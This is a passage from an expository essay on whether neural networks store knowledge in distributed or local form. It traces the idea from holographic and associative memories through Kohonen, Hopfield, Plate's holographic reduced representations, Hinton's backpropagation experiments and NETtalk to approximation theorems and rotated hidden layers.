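With *N* = 1,024 and *M* = 10, the Net can store 1,024² × 0.693/100, or about 7,270 pairs, before half its switches are on. During recall, each of the ten correct lines gets ten pulses. Each of the other 1,014 lines gets about five on average and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten, so about one of them fires by mistake.

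Only an infinitely large net would reach the limit of 0.69 bits per switch. That figure is based on 100 bits for a pattern of ten lines, which would be correct only if the order of the lines mattered. It does not, so a pattern carries about 78 bits, and the false line adds some uncertainty. Willshaw's full calculation for a net of this size gives 76% of the limit, or about 0.53 bits per switch.

Each pair in this net uses 100 switches, so storage is certainly spread out. There is less sharing than one might expect. At full load, about 69% of the switches that are on serve only one pair, and the rest serve two or more. (The switches that are off matter to every pair, because they keep the wrong lines silent.)

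The limit on storage is fairly sharp. When Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins simulated a Correlograph with 256 positions and five holes per pattern, it recalled three pairs perfectly. The average number of false spots per recall was 1.4 with five pairs and 7 with seven pairs. One remedy is to turn off a few old switches at random with each new pair. The memory can then keep learning indefinitely, but old pairs gradually fade unless they are stored again.

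Willshaw and colleagues also suggested how nerve tissue could form such a net. The input lines would be nerve fibres, the output lines the receiving branches of other cells, and each switch a synapse that becomes active when both cells fire together. David Marr had just independently proposed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, learns in much the same way.

### Damage to an Associative Net

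Suppose 20% of the active switches in the full 1,024-line net fail at random. A correct line then receives about 8 pulses on average instead of 10, and a wrong one about 4 instead of 5. If the threshold is lowered to 8, about 7 of the 10 correct lines fire, but so do about 12 wrong ones, because wrong lines vastly outnumber correct ones and a small fraction of them still receive 8 or more pulses. At a threshold of 7, nearly 9 correct lines fire, along with about 55 wrong ones.

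The result is much better if the net holds only 3,000 pairs. About a quarter of its switches are then on before the damage, and a threshold of 7 gives about 9 correct lines and 1 wrong one. The net therefore degrades gracefully only if it has spare capacity. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated the best settings for a net with a million lines each way that must still work after damage:

| Active switches that survive | Active lines per pattern | Pairs stored | Bits per switch |
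|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 1.7 billion | 0.54 |
| 90% | 31 | 370 million | 0.18 |
| 75% | 43 | 160 million | 0.10 |
| 50% | 84 | 39 million | 0.044 |

Preparing the Net for the loss of half its active switches reduces its capacity by more than nine-tenths. Simple copying would protect the data at least as well. At 0.044 bits per switch, a local memory could keep 23 copies of each bit, and if half the switches failed at random, the chance of losing all 23 copies of a given bit would be about one in eight million. But copying alone does not provide recall by association, which the Net does with the same switches.

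The location of the damage also matters. If a random half of the switches survives, it includes about half of those that each pair uses, so every pair is preserved in a weakened form. But removing every switch on the first 512 output lines stops those lines from ever firing again and does not affect the other half of each answer. Gabor's condition on holograms, that light from every point of the object must reach every point of the plate, has no counterpart here, because each output line depends only on its own switches.

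### Matrix memories

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced the switches with adjustable numbers. A key is a list of numbers *q*, and the item to store with it is another list *x*. For each pair, the memory multiplies every number in the key by every number in the item and adds the products to a table of weights. To recall an item, it multiplies the table by the key. With several pairs stored, key *q*₁ returns

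*x*₁(*q*₁ · *q*₁) + *x*₂(*q*₂ · *q*₁) + …,

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The equation has the same form as the one for the hologram. The wanted item comes back multiplied by the strength of its own key, and every other item comes back multiplied by the overlap between its key and the one in use. If the keys do not overlap at all, recall is perfect.

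For example, suppose the key (1, 1) is paired with the number 6 and the key (1, −1) with the number 2. The weights are 6 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (8, 4). The first key returns (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and the second returns (8 − 4)/2 = 2, where dividing by 2 corrects for the squared length of each key. Both weights help store both items, yet there is no cross-talk. If the second weight is lost, both keys return 4, so the items become indistinguishable.

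Kohonen also studied memories that keep only a random sample of the weights. With keys made of +1s and −1s and one stored item, about 100 weights for each number in the item are enough to recall it with 10% noise, however long the key is. If the key has 10,000 numbers, that is 1% of the full matrix. In a simulation, Kohonen stored two pictures on a grid of 140 points, using 4,000 weights that each linked two randomly chosen points. Given part of a picture, the memory recalled most of the rest. Although it involves no light, waves or Fourier transform, a large matrix of this kind is holographic in the strict sense, since every sufficiently large random sample of the weights holds a noisy version of everything stored.

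The Associative Net is close to Kohonen's matrix with every weight capped at 1 and a threshold at the output. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that adds feedback. Each unit is +1 or −1, and the weight between two units is the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their values. Starting from a damaged pattern, the units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input, until nothing changes. Suppose four units store the pattern +, −, +, + and the last one starts as −. Its weighted inputs from the other three are all positive, so it switches to + and the pattern is restored. Hopfield found that a network of *N* units could hold about 0.15*N* random patterns before errors became severe.

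Each of these memories stores an item with a fixed rule, rather than through a general training procedure such as backpropagation.

### Holographic Reduced Representations

Matrix memories have trouble with facts that contain other facts. Linking two lists of 1,000 numbers takes a million products, and linking the result to a third list takes a billion. In 1991 the computer scientist Tony Plate proposed Holographic Reduced Representations, which compress the products back into a list of the original length. The operation is called circular convolution. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and places each product according to the sum of their positions, counting from zero and returning to zero after the last position. The lists (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), for example, combine as follows:

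- position 0: 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5
- position 1: 2 × 3 = 6
- position 2: 1 × 1 = 1

The result is (5, 6, 1). *Hyper-Dimensional Fingerprints as Molecular Representations* (2026) describes this as projecting the full table of products onto a single list. The Correlograph compresses the Associative Net's switches similarly, by merging all pairs of positions that have the same offset.

*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes a quicker way to get the same result, by taking the Fourier transform of both lists, multiplying them component by component, and transforming back. *Robust Reasoning and Learning with Brain-Inspired Representations under Hardware-Induced Nonlinearities* (2026) uses a version in which the lists stay in Fourier form and every component has strength 1, so only the phases carry information. Combining two lists then means adding their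 phases. If "colour" has a phase of 40° in some component and "red" has 100°, the combination has 140°, and subtracting the phase of "colour" gives back the 100° of "red". The hologram recovers a missing object by the same arithmetic.

To describe a red square, a program combines "colour" with "red" and "shape" with "square", then adds the two results to make one list. A query for the colour returns "red" plus noise. Some of the noise comes from the other pair. *Geodesic Flow Matching for Denoising High-Dimensional Structured Representations* (2026) notes that it grows with the number of items stored. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) traces another part to Fourier components whose strength differs from 1, which the usual method of separating two lists does not fully undo. The program therefore compares the answer with all the lists it knows and picks the closest.

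This comparison works because long random lists hardly resemble one another. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) draws each number at random so that any two lists are almost at right angles. With lists of 1,000 phase-coded numbers and ten combined pairs, the right answer scores about 1 and wrong answers typically score within 0.1 of zero. With 100 pairs, wrong answers typically score within about 0.3 of zero, and mistakes become likely if the program stores many lists. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) identifies this build-up of noise as the main drawback of Plate's method, because it limits how deeply facts can be nested inside one another.

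Researchers still use these representations. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* builds them into a program for solving visual puzzles, *Hyper-Dimensional Fingerprints as Molecular Representations* uses them to describe molecules, and *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* applies them to messages between AI agents. In the standard form, a person chooses the operation and a random number generator supplies the lists, so the code is distributed because someone designed it that way. Some recent systems mix design with learning. In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), a neural network processes several tasks at once by combining each task's data with a separate key, and the keys start random but change during training. *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses a neural network to learn the representations.

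### Feldman's objections

Five years before Plate's proposal, Feldman argued that no holographic code could represent concepts in a brain. He used "holographic" broadly, so he was arguing more against holographic patterns of activity than against holographic storage in the weights.

Feldman's first objection was cross-talk. If "grandmother" is a pattern over all the units and so is "White House", then thinking of grandmother at the White House superimposes the two patterns and garbles both. Using fewer active units per concept reduces the overlap. Feldman took a result from Willshaw's work that the number of active units should grow only with the logarithm of the network's size. A network of a million units should therefore use about 20 per concept, which he called "suspiciously close" to what a compact code would need.

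A defender of distributed codes can accept that number, because twenty active units still form a pattern and each unit belongs to many patterns. Feldman estimated that at most 10,000 neurons in the brain could be connected as densely as a matrix memory requires. An Associative Net of that size, with 13 active lines per pattern, could hold about 400,000 pairs, and each line would take part in more than 500 of them. This is a distributed representation by the usual definition, and the storage in the switches is distributed too. The objection rules out codes in which most units are active at once, but the most efficient of the Edinburgh memories had never used such a code. Feldman's own proposal, overlapping groups of 3 to 100 units, is similar to theirs.

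Feldman's objection about communication is harder to answer. Suppose the visual system has to send the concept of an object in view to the speech system. If the concept occupies all the units, the connection must be as wide as the whole representation, and the brain has far fewer long-distance connections than local ones. Linking a concept of 1,000 units to 50 others would take 50,000 connections, while routing it through one intermediate unit would take 1,050. Feldman said that sending only a sample of the units would amount to using a compact code. But part of a hologram can stand in for the whole. By Feldman's count, 100 on-off units can form about 10³⁰ patterns, so a link of 100 fibres could identify any concept, and an associative memory at the far end could restore the full pattern.

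Sending several concepts at once would still cause cross-talk, and Feldman thought that using attention to send them one at a time would be far too slow. People react to many things within a few hundred milliseconds, only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to respond, and a single frame of a cowboy film contains a posse, a horse, a rider, a saddle and a hat.

Feldman also complained that holographic concepts had no internal structure. Nobody had shown how such a code could represent the fact that grandmother's left leg is slightly shorter than her right, or answer a question about the colour of her hair. Plate's method can do both, by combining "hair colour" with "white" and adding the result to the rest of what is known about her. Noise limits how much it can represent this way, and each question takes a separate step. The method also needs a stored collection of clean lists to compare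 answers with. If that collection keeps each list in its own place, as a simple program would, then part of the system is a local memory. A Hopfield network could clean up the answers using distributed storage, but its capacity is also limited.

The last objection concerned invariance. A chair looks different from every angle, yet all the views must lead to the same concept. The Correlograph can handle a pattern that has moved sideways, but not a chair that has been turned around. Willshaw and colleagues admitted in 1970 that neither their memories nor van Heerden's hologram explained the flexibility of human perception. Feldman conceded that the many views of one's grandmother are as difficult for a code with one neuron per concept as for a hologram. All these memories need something else to turn the raw input into suitable patterns first. Willshaw assumed in his thesis that each message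 would arrive as a list of ones and zeros with the right number of ones.

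## The case that learning a function produces distributed representations

The hologram also influenced the rival explanation. It sparked the interest in memory of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he recalls a school friend talking in about 1965 about Lashley and the idea that brains might spread memories out as holograms do. In On the Media's *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a 2023 radio interview, he says this seemed much more interesting than the usual comparison of memory with a filing cabinet.

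Hinton went to Edinburgh in 1972 to study under Longuet-Higgins, but he arrived too late to work on holographic memories with him. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh in 2024 that Longuet-Higgins was then giving up on neural networks and spent years trying to persuade him to do the same. Willshaw was one of the few people there who still believed in neural networks. Either Willshaw or Buneman introduced Hinton to an early version of the problem of hidden units.

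The Edinburgh memories could link two patterns only if somebody supplied both. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models*, explain that in such memories the inputs or outputs fix the state of every unit, so no units are free to form new representations. That leaves open which patterns a network deep inside the brain, far from the senses and muscles, should use. Backpropagation offered an answer by letting training determine the patterns.

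### Why training should spread knowledge out

When a network learns a new item, backpropagation slightly changes every weight that carried a signal and affected the error. It has no step that assigns the item to a particular place in the network.

Hinton and colleagues explained in their 1986 chapter why these changes need not erase what the network has already learned. Suppose 10,000 units, each +1 or −1, represent chimpanzees, and the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. It changes each outgoing weight by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the output for this pattern, so the output rises by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. For an unrelated pattern, about half the changes raise the output and half lower it, so the output typically moves by only about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

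If the pattern for gorillas matches the one for chimpanzees on 80% of the units, the output for gorillas rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The network now predicts that gorillas like onions too, although its training did not include that fact. With one unit per animal, learning about chimpanzees would change nothing for gorillas unless the designer added some other mechanism. The same effect of shared weights that causes cross-talk between unrelated facts is useful generalization when the facts are related.

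A network also usually has too few hidden units to give each case its own. Sejnowski and Rosenberg describe how a local network could compute any function of on-off inputs by using one hidden unit for each possible input pattern, but each extra input doubles the number of hidden units required. A smaller network has to represent many cases with shared parts, and those parts may also work for cases outside its training data. If all this is right, training ordinarily produces distributed storage without waves.

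Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed codes use a network's units efficiently. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) argued that backpropagation can construct useful codes when the task does not specify what the hidden units should do. The strongest version of the claim, that function approximation alone produces distributed representations, goes further than these founding papers. The early experiments are a good place to start testing it.

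### Two hidden units for 64 patterns

Rumelhart and colleagues trained one network to decide whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. It had two hidden units and learned from all 64 possible patterns. On one side of the middle, the weights into the first hidden unit settled close to the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The weights on the other side mirrored them with opposite signs. A symmetrical pattern therefore gives a weighted sum of zero, and any other pattern gives a nonzero sum. For example, with weights 1, 2, 4, −4, −2, −1, the pattern 1 0 1 1 0 1 gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 0, while 1 0 1 1 0 0 gives 1. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so every asymmetrical pattern turns on one of the two units, which turns the output off.

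A local solution would use eight hidden units, one for each symmetrical pattern, whereas the learned solution dedicates nothing to any single pattern. But the network does not degrade gracefully. Reversing an asymmetrical pattern changes the sign of its weighted sum, so each hidden unit detects half of the 56 asymmetrical patterns. Removing either unit would make the network classify 28 asymmetrical patterns as symmetrical. The network also had to share its hidden units among patterns, because its designers gave it only two.

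### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a network could discover features that nobody had given it. He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. The trees contained 104 facts, expressed using twelve relationships such as father, wife and aunt. For example, given "Colin" and "has aunt", the network should turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts.

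The input had a separate unit for each person and each relationship, so it gave no information about which people were alike. The 24 person units fed into six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another six. Both groups of six fed into 12 central units, which fed into six more, and those fed into 24 output units, one per person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times.

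One of the six units for people came to distinguish the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The other units mostly ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position in the family tree. None of the six encoded the person's sex. Hinton thought this was because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), and one of the six relationship units encoded that.

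Features like these let the network use a few rules in place of many separate facts. One such rule, that the answer has the same nationality as the person asked about, applies to all 104 facts. Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association would have failed, because during training the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers.

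Eight test questions are not many, but the learned features are good evidence that training can find structure that is only implicit in the examples. They are weaker evidence about why the code was distributed, because six units were too few to give each of the 24 people a separate one. Also, each person's pattern was spread over several units, but one unit was devoted almost entirely to nationality, so the code was distributed for people but close to local for nationality.

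Hinton also shrank all the weights by 0.2% after every change to make them easier to interpret. This is equivalent to penalizing the sum of their squares. One weight of 2 adds 4 to this sum, while two weights of 1 add only 2 in total, so the penalty is smaller when units share a job. Hinton noticed that the penalty sometimes produced two units with nearly the same weights, each half as large as a single unit would need. The network could fit its 100 examples without the penalty, in 573 passes, but the published weights come from training with it.

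### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues also argued that distributed codes can be more precise than local ones, even though each unit is less precise. They called the method coarse coding. Suppose 100 on-off units must record the position of a dot in a square 10 centimetres wide. A local code divides the square into 100 small squares and gives each one a unit, so it distinguishes ten positions as the dot moves straight across.

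If each unit instead has a circle, with overlapping circles centred at random, the dot turns on every unit whose circle contains it. As it crosses, the dot passes through every circle whose centre lies within one radius of its path. With a radius of 2 centimetres, those centres lie in a strip 4 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres long, which contains about 40. The code changes each time the dot enters or leaves a circle, so it changes about 80 times.

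| Code, with 100 units | Units on for one dot | Positions distinguished along a line |
|---|---|---|
| Separate squares | 1 | 10 |
| Circles of radius 1 cm | about 3 | about 40 |
| Circles of radius 2 cm | about 13 | about 80 |

No single unit says much about where the dot is, but only a small region lies inside all the active circles and outside all the others. In general, the accuracy is proportional to

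*n* · *r*ᵏ⁻¹,

where *n* is the number of units, *r* the radius and *k* the number of dimensions. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

The advantage depends on what the network has to represent. If two dots are close together, the same circles contain both, and the code doesn't distinguish between the possible combinations of positions. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be no wider than the usual distance between dots. Nearby dots also have similar effects on the rest of the network, which helps only if the task calls for similar responses to them. For crowded scenes, a local code may be better. An engineer might choose a distributed code for its efficiency, but training won't necessarily produce one.

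### A network with room for a local code

A simulation in the same chapter comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Hinton and colleagues taught a network to connect 20 three-letter words with their meanings. It had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for features of meaning. They chose the meanings at random, so there was no regular relationship between spelling and meaning. There were enough middle units for each word to have had its own.

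The network learned a distributed code anyway, in which each middle unit helped to represent many words and each word used many middle units. After long training, 99.9% of its answers were correct. Removing any one middle unit typically made errors slightly more frequent for several words, rather than deleting one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

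Hinton and colleagues then added random noise to every weight into or out of the middle units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. When they left a few words out of the retraining, performance on those words also improved substantially. They called this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations, since it would not happen if each word had a separate unit.

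An example with two weights shows how such recovery can happen. Suppose both weights are 3, item A has the input (2, 1) and item B has the input (1, 2), so the correct output for each is 9. Noise raises both weights to 4, which raises both outputs to 12. Retraining on A alone changes the weights in proportion to A's input, to 2.8 and 3.4. This returns A's output to 9 and also lowers B's to 9.6. Retraining on A doesn't always help B. If the noise had raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount, the same retraining would have increased B's error. Averaged over random noise, though, retraining on A reduces B's squared error by 64% in this example.

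Neither a shortage of units nor generalization can explain why this network spread each word across several units, which is good evidence that something in the training favours a distributed code. But the network was a Boltzmann machine, not a network trained by backpropagation. Its units switch on and off partly at random, so a word that relied on one unit could be lost whenever that unit happened to be off. This noise may itself favour a distributed code, in which case fitting the function was not the only cause.

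### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) applied the method to a practical problem. It introduced NETtalk, a network that learns to turn written English into speech sounds. English spelling has rules with many exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have". Commercial systems of the time stored common words in a table and applied hand-written rules to the rest, while NETtalk used one set of weights for all words.

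NETtalk receives seven letters at a time and has to give the sound of the middle one. Each letter position has 29 units, for the alphabet, punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units feed into 80 hidden units, which feed into 26 output units for stress and features of speech such as "nasal" or "voiced". A local code with one hidden unit for every possible seven-character input would need 29⁷ hidden units, or about 17 billion. NETtalk has 18,629 weights, counting thresholds, and training adjusted all of them after every word.

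On the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units got at most 82% of the sounds right, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then tried the larger network on a dictionary of 20,012 words. It got 77% right before any further training and 90% after five passes through the dictionary. It could not have memorized the dictionary, which takes nearly two million bits, since by their estimate the weights of the 80-unit network hold only about 80,000. The network must therefore have used the same knowledge of English spelling for most of the words, though some of the saving in bits came from getting some sounds wrong.

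To test resistance to damage, Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random number to every weight of a trained network whose weights had an average magnitude of 0.77. Performance hardly changed until the random numbers ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and then fell gradually as the range grew. After heavier damage (−1.2 to 1.2), the network recovered rapidly during its first pass through the training text and more slowly after that.

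This is graceful degradation, but it is not strong evidence for distributed storage, because noise in every weight affects every item however the network stores them. A table with separate weights for each word would also tolerate small errors, and its performance would decline gradually as they grew. To distinguish distributed storage from such a table, an experimenter has to destroy some weights completely and leave the others alone, as in the word network.

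Another experiment, on a smaller NETtalk, gives clearer evidence of shared weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network on random strings of letters with random pronunciations, so that no rule could help, and then went back to training it on ordinary words. Its memory of the random strings faded during this later training, which would not happen if each string had its own weights. The network retained the strings longer when their repetitions were spaced among other words than when they were repeated all at once. People show the same effect when they study. This is probably because spaced practice leads to weight changes that survive the learning of other words.

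For a typical input, about 20% of the hidden units were highly active and most of the rest were nearly silent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg placed this code between a local one, with one or two active units, and a "holographic" one in Feldman's broad sense, with all the units taking part. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several patterns of spelling and sound. This is a distributed representation by the usual definition, and it arose from training. It is not evidence that every large part of the network holds a blurred version of the whole.

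None of this established that brains learn the same way. Hinton and his colleagues said backpropagation was not a plausible model of learning in the brain, because it sends error signals backwards through the connections.

### Networks trained separately

Networks that start from different random weights can learn similar codes, which suggests that training does not settle on a code by accident. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared three NETtalks. For each of the 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they calculated the average activity of every hidden unit, then grouped the pairings whose activity was most alike. The groupings were almost the same in all three networks, even though their weights were completely different. Vowels separated completely from consonants. Vowel pairings were grouped by letter, and consonant pairings by how similar they sounded.

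Some of this agreement probably came from the human-designed output code. It mostly used different speech features for vowels and consonants, so all three networks had to produce quite different outputs for them. However, the code doesn't obviously explain why vowels were grouped by letter.

Backpropagation still trains today's networks, including large language models (*Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots*, Physics Today, 2024). Similar agreement appears at a much larger scale. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world. To compare two networks, they found each test item's nearest neighbours in each network's activity and counted how many neighbours the two networks shared. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more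 tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with image networks when the language models received captions and the image networks received the matching pictures.

The highest score for agreement between language and images was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this should count as strong, but it is well above chance, since two random lists of ten neighbours from 1,000 items would share about 1%. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger form of the idea on text. They trained a program to translate one model's representations into another's without any matched examples, and it succeeded for several pairs of models. That should be possible only if the two sets of representations have much the same shape.

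Some other measures can exaggerate how similar two networks are. If a network has far more units than there are test items, even random patterns of activity will all be about equally far apart. Two unrelated networks then seem to arrange the items in the same way, and they appear more similar the wider they are.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the networks use distributed codes, because these comparisons depend on the distances between items, not on the activity of individual units. Suppose one network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), with one unit for each animal. Another represents them as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), using both units for each animal. The distance between cat and dog is 1.41 in both networks, so the two codes match perfectly, although the first is local and the second is distributed.

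Convergence shows that learned representations are not arbitrary, but separately trained networks usually share much more than the function they learn. They train on similar data, have similar layers, start from small random weights and change them by similar rules. Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations suit a network that must do many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find a good one, and training tends to produce simple solutions. Only the first comes from the functions that the network has to fit. To find out how much fitting a function contributes, an experimenter would have to keep the function fixed and vary the network's size or the way it learns.

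## The case that a function does not determine its representation

On paper, it is easy to construct two networks that give the same output for every input and then compare what happens inside them. Such comparisons are the main support for the third view, that a function does not determine its representation.

### What the approximation theorems guarantee

The claim that neural networks can approximate any function rests on theorems that several mathematicians proved at about the same time. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1 as closely as desired. The activation function in these networks is a continuous S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 on one side and at 1 on the other. The theorem sets no limit on the number of hidden units or the size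 of the weights.

The proof works by contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function, there would be a nonzero weighting of the points in the input space, with positive and negative weights, under which the outputs of every possible hidden unit added up to zero. A very steep S-curve is almost a step, and sums of steps can approximate sine and cosine waves, so every wave would add up to zero too. Only a weighting that is zero everywhere has this property, so networks can approximate every continuous function. The waves are a tool of the proof and don't imply that the network uses a Fourier code. The proof doesn't construct a network, so it doesn't show what the hidden units would encode.

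Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar theorem for any hidden unit whose output rises from 0 to 1, even if it jumps. They also showed that *n* hidden units are enough to fit any *n* data points exactly, but each unit need not store a single point. For example, the earlier curve through 2, 3 and 6 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 can be fitted by three hidden units that switch on at 1, 2 and 3 and stay on for all larger inputs, with output weights of 2, 1 and 3. An input of 3 turns on all three units and gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Removing the middle unit changes the outputs to 2, 2 and 5, so two of the three are wrong.

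Cybenko also obtained similar results for hidden units of other shapes. If the units compute sine and cosine waves, the output is a Fourier series and every unit responds across the whole range of inputs. A unit can instead be a box, which outputs 1 inside one region and 0 everywhere else. Networks of boxes can make the average error as small as desired, and small boxes that tile the input space form a purely local code. So universal approximation is compatible with a local code, a Fourier code and many codes in between.

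Berzal (2026) points out in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* that the theorems also leave open how many units a given accuracy requires, whether training will find the right weights, and whether a network trained on limited data will do well on new data.

### Local codes and random codes

Some very good function approximators store everything locally. A lookup table holds one answer for each input. A nearest-neighbour program stores examples with their answers and returns the answer for the example closest to the input. With enough examples, it can approximate any continuous function as closely as a neural network can.

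Such a program may even resist damage. Suppose it stores the square of every number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and someone deletes the entry for 0.5. The program will use the entry for 0.499 or 0.501 and return 0.249 or 0.251 instead of 0.25. The error is small even though the storage is local, because the function is smooth and neighbouring entries hold almost the same value.

In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit has a centre, the input to which it responds most strongly. Its activity is exp(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *d* is the distance from the centre and *s* is a width that the designer usually chooses. Put three such units at 1, 2 and 3 and fit the same three points as before:

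| | Width 0.2 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the three units for an input of 2 | almost 0, 1, almost 0 | 0.88, 1, 0.88 |
| Output weights | 2, 3, 6 | about 23, −46, 33 |
| Outputs at 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| Outputs without the middle unit | 2, 0, 6 | about 42, 49, 46 |

Both networks fit the data exactly. Changing the width turns a local code into a distributed one, and here the distributed code is far more fragile. Its large weights almost cancel one another, so losing one ruins the fit. Pareschi notes that the centres and widths can also be adjustable, in which case training has some influence over how local the code is.

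A network can also have a distributed code without any learning in the hidden layer. A designer can draw the weights into the hidden units at random, leave them fixed, and train only the output weights. If each hidden unit responds to about half of all inputs, each input will activate about half of the units. Suppose three random units respond to items A, B and C with the activities (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so that each item activates two units and each unit responds to two items. Output weights of −0.5, 2.5 and 3.5 then give the required answers, 2, 3 and 6. Removing the third unit changes the answers to 2, −0.5 and 2.5.

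If a network has at least as many random hidden units as data points, some choice of output weights generally fits the data exactly. Distributed activity in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training made it distributed, because it may have been distributed before training. An experimenter should compare the network's activity before and after training.

### Rotating the hidden layer

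The clearest argument for the third view needs only a network with two layers of weights and no bend at the hidden units. Its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and its hidden activity is *W*₁*x*. Now choose any table of numbers *Q* that has an inverse. Replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The output becomes

*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

which is the same as before for every possible input. But the hidden activity has changed from *W*₁*x* to *QW*₁*x*. No amount of input and output data could distinguish the two networks.

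Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has to copy two items, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If *W*₁ and *W*₂ pass each number along unchanged, each item has its own hidden unit. If *Q* then rotates the hidden activities by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the distributed code that stood for "cat" and "dog" in the previous section. The new output weights undo the rotation. The first output is 0.71 times the sum of the two hidden activities, and the second is 0.71 times the difference between them, with the first subtracted from the second.

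The two networks differ when they lose their second hidden unit:

| | Local network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Output for (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Output for (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Squared error for each item | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The local network loses one item completely and keeps the other intact, while in the rotated network both items are equally damaged. The average damage is the same for the two networks.

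Which outcome is better depends on how the output is used. If a user only needs to know which item is present and picks the larger output, the rotated network still identifies both items. If the network had lost its first hidden unit instead, it would have returned (0.5, 0.5) for both, making them indistinguishable.

The difference can be large in a bigger network. With 100 items and 100 hidden units, a rotation can give every item an activity of 0.1 or −0.1 in each unit. Removing half of the units at random then produces a total squared error of 50 in both the local and the rotated network. The local network loses 50 items completely. In the rotated network, the correct output falls to 0.5 for every item, but the other outputs typically differ from zero by only about 0.05, so picking the largest output still identifies all 100 items.

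This advantage depends on spare capacity, because identifying one item at a time takes far fewer than 100 units. If all 100 items could be present at once, each with its own strength, the remaining 50 units could not represent 100 independent strengths, so no choice of output weights would recover them.

Distributing items over hidden units spreads the error from a lost unit across items, but only redundancy reduces that error. If the small local network has two hidden units per item, each supplying half of the item's output, losing one unit lowers one item's output to 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.125 instead of 0.5. Duplicating the units of the rotated network also reduces the error to 0.125.

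### Networks with elephants inside

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution a two-layer linear network can have for a given task, provided the hidden layer is not too narrow. They divided the solutions into overlapping classes by what each minimizes besides the error. In this table, "size" means a sum of squares.

| Class | What else it minimizes | Do the training data determine how similar any two items' hidden activities are? |
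|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | The size of the overall map from input to output | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | The size of the hidden activity plus that of the output weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | The size of all the weights | Yes |

To show how free the representations in the first two classes are, Braun and colleagues used a task in which the items belong to nested categories, as a canary is both a bird and an animal. They found a solution in which the items' hidden activities, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The network performs the task perfectly, but the distances between these points do not reflect the categories. Braun and colleagues call this representation task-agnostic. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar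 hidden activity. The minimum weight-norm solutions reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

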